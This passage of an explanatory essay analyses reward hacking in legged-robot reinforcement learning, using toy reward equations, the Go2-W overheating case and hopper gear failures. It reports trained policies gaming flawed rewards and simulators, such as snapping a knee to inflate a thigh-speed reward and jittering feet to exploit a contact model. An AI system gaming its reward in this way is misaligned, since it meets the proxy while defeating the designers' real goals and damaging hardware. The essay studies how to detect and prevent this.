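Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot and three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

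That example allows only a short list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same score. The result also holds when only near-optimal policies are allowed.

A walking reward without a temperature term is therefore almost certainly hackable, but this means only that some pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, citing experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found hacking in five. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise objects that hackability doesn't show whether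 the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to something an engineer could check. It starts from a reference policy under which the training reward and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the training reward scores lower on the true reward than the reference policy does.

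For heat, the reference could be the manufacturer's controller. The Go2's learned baseline lasted 111 minutes without a payload and Unitree's controller lasted about two hours, but the routes and room temperatures differed, so this comparison is weak evidence. Even if the learned policy clearly ran hotter than the reference, the comparison would not explain why.

### A test with two variables

A small example separates the explanations. Let $t$ be torque effort and $w$ the strength of impacts, which has no penalty of its own. Neither can be negative, and $w$ has a physical maximum. Suppose first that harder impacts help the robot, perhaps through a stronger push-off:

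$$R = t + w - t^2$$

The slope of the reward in $t$ is $1 - 2t$, so $t$ settles at 0.5. The slope in $w$ is always 1, so training raises $w$ to its physical maximum.

Now suppose that impacts don't help and that absorbing them takes torque:

$$R = t - (t + w)^2$$

The slope in $w$ is $-2(t+w)$, which is never positive, so $w$ falls to zero and $t$ again settles at 0.5. The torque penalty has removed the impacts, even though no term penalizes them explicitly.

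If $w$ has no effect on the reward, then $R = t - t^2$. Torque again settles at 0.5, but $w$ stays wherever it was. A log of torque would look the same in all three cases.

Unpenalized stress therefore rises only where it helps the policy earn more reward. The theorem on omitted attributes has a stronger conclusion because it assumes that sacrificing an omitted attribute always brings some gain.

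Real robots complicate this. The task may require a minimum $w$, since a robot can't hold 3 kg without some torque at the wrist. The slope also comes from the simulator, which may be wrong. And since heat builds up too slowly to affect the reward, the test has to measure the torque that produces it.

The practical way to run the test on hardware is to penalize the stress and see whether the robot gets worse at its task.

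### Stress that improved performance

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, trained a 12.45 kg one-legged robot to do a front flip. The reward favored fast rotation of the whole body in the air and mildly penalized torque. In simulation, the knee motor worked close to the limit of the torque and speed it could deliver together around take-off. More torque gave a faster flip, so the policy used nearly all the torque available, which is how $w$ behaves in the first equation.

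Several cases from earlier sections fit the same pattern, though less conclusively. Sony's aibo lost some of its ability to climb slopes when it learned to walk quietly. The A1's higher posture kept it cooler but limited it on stairs. In the soccer case, gears broke, but walking was much faster and kicks were harder.

### Stress that bought little

A hopper policy trained without a term for gear load completed one flip on hardware, but on the second attempt a gear in an ankle motor fractured on landing. The policy's reward penalized contact impulse (force multiplied by time), torque and foot slip, with barriers on joint angle and speed. The simulation also clipped torques to what the motors could deliver. On the real robot, Kang and colleagues checked whether torque stayed within its limits at the knee around take-off, whereas the broken gear was in the ankle.

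They then penalized the torque that ground contact sends into the joints. The penalty alone wasn't enough, because an impact is so brief that later reward could outweigh the penalty for an occasional overload. So the researchers also gave each extreme overload a 50% chance of ending the episode.

With the new policy, the robot completed eight flips without a failure. It landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. The estimated peak load on the gear fell from about 21 to 17 N·m. Since the robot still completed its flips, most of the removed load had probably added little reward. One fracture is almost no evidence about the failure rate, but the lower and later peak supports the explanation.

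Olaf's loud footsteps look similar. The impact term smoothed out a small dip in the foot's mid-swing path but otherwise left the animators' motion largely intact, so the hard landings had helped the robot follow that motion only slightly more accurately.

The Go2's crouch probably belongs here too, at least on flat ground. The thermal policy followed commands slightly worse on stairs, so the crouch may have helped there. A policy trained on mixed terrain could then keep a posture on flat floors that helps only on stairs.

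*Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) tests a two-legged robot with and without powered toes. Training occasionally produced unrealistic postures that held high torque at particular joints, and the researchers suppressed them with a penalty of the same form as the A1's thermal reward. If these postures had earned much reward, training should have found them in most runs. Since they appeared only occasionally, it looks more like training ignored the stress than pushed it up.

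### Task load and simulator error

Some stress comes from weight the robot has to support. FALCON's wrist motors had to hold up the payload, and the lighter Open Ant's own weight overloaded its knees. Better posture can reduce such a load, but only to a point, beyond which the only remedies are a lighter task or stronger motors.

Other stress comes from mistakes in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the policy exploits the training environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The fix is generally to change the reward in the first case and to repair the environment in the second.

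In Kang and colleagues' hopper experiments, policies exploited both a flaw in the reward and a flaw in the simulated motor limits. When the reward was based on the thigh's rotation speed, the policy snapped the knee open and shut. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the robot never left the ground. When they instead trained with fixed limits on torque and speed, the policy relied on combinations of the two that a real motor can't produce. It completed the flip in that simulation but failed once the simulator included the motor's true limits.

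The Open Ant's policy also exploited its simulated environment, by jittering the robot's feet to make it slide. Lupu and colleagues then tested the simulator with high-frequency motor commands to make sure that the robot no longer slid. Penalizing jitter would have hidden the problem without fixing the faulty contact model.

Even after such repairs, a higher simulated reward may not mean better walking. Lupu and colleagues picked ten policies from 2,304 trained in simulation and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best in simulation ranked sixth on hardware. If a policy gains its last bit of simulated reward by adding stress, the real robot may undergo that stress without walking any better.

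### The Go2-W's overheated hip

The best-documented case of stress moving between joints involves the Go2-W, a wheeled robot. Matsuzawa and colleagues prepared it for the Tsukuba Challenge, an annual outdoor test of autonomous robots in Japan. The course was about 2.8 km long and included pavements, a park and stairs.

In October 2025, the team drove the robot along the course by remote control, using the manufacturer's walking controller. The robot stopped after 1.4 km and 36 minutes, when the rear-left hip motor reached 86 °C. A second run the next day ended after 26 minutes, and the same motor again heated fastest.

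The robot's legs spread partly because of its shape. Each wheel touches the ground slightly outside its hip joint, so the body's weight keeps pushing the legs apart, and the wheels can't steer back inward. In a short test, hip torque climbed during 6 m of straight driving and dropped after a turn, because the robot had to lift its feet to turn.

In December, the robot completed the course six times using the team's learned policies. It used the flat-ground policy, which regularly lifts the feet, everywhere except on the stairs. Each run took more than an hour, and the hottest motor peaked between 51 and 68 °C. People intervened in two runs, because of a misplaced road cone and an oncoming vehicle.

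The table gives each motor's mean squared torque on the course, in squared newton-meters, averaged over the two October runs and the six December runs. The values come from the motor controllers' own estimates.

| Controller | Hip | Thigh | Calf | Wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 18.1 | 5.0 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 43.0 |
| Learned policies | 11.5 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 1.2 | 52.0 |

Hip load fell by 36%, while thigh load almost quadrupled and the total rose by 21%. The extra total load did little harm here because the thigh motors cool better than the hip motors. The battery, which started the final run at 89%, still had 46% left at the end.

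Cooler weather also helped. The air was 25 to 27 °C in October and 7 to 13 °C in December. Adding the difference of about 16 degrees to the hottest December reading gives roughly 84 °C, just below the cut-off. That estimate may be too high, because in one run the robot's wheels became entangled with another robot's, which heated the motors sharply. The separate comparison at 28 °C, in which motor temperature leveled off near 60 °C under the learned policy, is better evidence that the new gait itself solved the problem.

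### Was the overheating controller learned?

The manufacturer hasn't disclosed whether its controller is a trained network, a hand-designed controller or a mix of the two, so the robot's overheating can't count as evidence about what reinforcement learning does to unpenalized quantities.

The team's own policy for rough terrain is more relevant, because it was certainly learned. It also rolled with its wheels on the ground and concentrated load and heat in particular joints, which ruled out long runs. Its reward penalized torques beyond the limits, joint angles near their limits, slip, and uneven torque between the legs. Matsuzawa and colleagues don't report its temperatures or whether it stayed within its torque limits, so this evidence is only qualitative.

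The hip load probably didn't earn reward directly, since hip torque doesn't move the robot forward. But with the lighter rough-terrain settings for two penalties, all three test policies learned to roll, which suggests that rolling was easier or earned more reward under those settings. Both explanations are therefore partly right, because training favored a gait that loaded the hips and didn't penalize the load.

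### When a penalty moves the load

Suppose two joints have to share a fixed load, $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. If the reward penalizes neither joint, every split earns the same reward. If it penalizes only the first, through $-w_1^2$, the best policy sets $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$. Training now pushes load onto the second joint because doing so increases the reward. Penalizing both joints, through $-w_1^2 - w_2^2$, gives an even split.

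This is the theorem's mechanism on a small scale, and it explains why the team behind the racing G1 also penalized the joints next to the overheating hip. On the Go2-W, the penalty for uneven torque compares each joint with the same joint on the other legs:

$$r_{\text{uneven}} = -c\sum_{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\big(\bar\tau_{i,k}-\bar\tau_k\big)^2}$$

Here $c$ is the weight, $\bar\tau_{i,k}$ is the recent average torque at joint $k$ of leg $i$, and $\bar\tau_k$ is the mean over the four legs. An equal load on all four thighs incurs no penalty, however large it is. The formula therefore didn't stop the load from moving to the thighs, and the result was safe only because those motors had spare cooling capacity.

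Load can also move through the mechanism. Two motors drive the hopper's ankle through a closed linkage, which can redistribute the force of a landing between the motors. This is why penalizing the impulse at the foot didn't protect the gear.

Training may also have replaced some of the Go2-W's heat stress with impact stress. The new gait lifts each foot about every half second, so each wheel lands roughly 7,200 times per hour of driving. The air-filled tires soften these landings, but the study doesn't measure contact force or gear wear.

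The flat-ground policy was also worse at climbing stairs. In simulation, it climbed steps of up to 7 cm in at least 90% of trials, while the rough-terrain policy climbed steps of up to 23 cm at that rate. But the flat-ground policy's training included fewer and easier stairs, so its cooler gait may not be the cause.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the objective repeatedly as problems shift. They prove that an objective containing the attributes that currently matter most raises the designer's total value for small enough changes, if the optimizer doesn't waste resources. The designer must then choose the attributes again before the state moves too far. Robot engineers already do a rough version of this when they add a term to the objective after a part breaks, but they learn which attribute mattered only after the damage is done.

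### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would train policies with and without one protective term, keep everything else the same, and log every hardware load throughout training. Comparing only the finished policies shows that the term worked, but not whether the stress had been rising. The explanations predict different results:

| Source of the stress | Trend without the term | Effect of adding the term |
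|---|---|---|
| It earns reward | Rises with reward in most runs | Stress falls, and so does performance |
| Training ignores it | No consistent trend, and runs differ | Stress falls at little cost |
| The task requires it | Rises when the robot learns the task, then levels off | Stress falls only if the robot does less |
| Simulator error | Rises with simulated reward | Simulated reward falls, but the real robot does no worse |

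If knee shocks kept growing after walking speed had leveled off, that would be especially strong evidence that training was pushing them up. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the problem also appeared late. The training reward and the true reward improved together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the training reward kept rising.

The saved policies should all walk the same test course, because many training setups move robots to harder terrain as they improve, which raises the load by itself. They should also run without the random variation that training adds to their actions, which itself causes shaking. The experiment should record impacts at every physics step and, for heat, the temperature at which each motor is predicted to level off, rather than its current temperature. Each version needs several training runs, because differences between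 runs are part of what the experiment measures. A few saved policies from each version should be tested on the real robot to expose simulator errors.

Existing studies come close to answering this question. Ségas and colleagues used five training runs per policy, but they changed several reward terms together and compared policies from late in training. Kang and colleagues changed only the protection against gear load, and *Olaf* changed only the foot-impact term, but both compared finished policies. Tracking stress during training would mostly take little extra work, because the simulator already computes joint torques, contact forces and sliding speeds at every step, and researchers would only have to save them.
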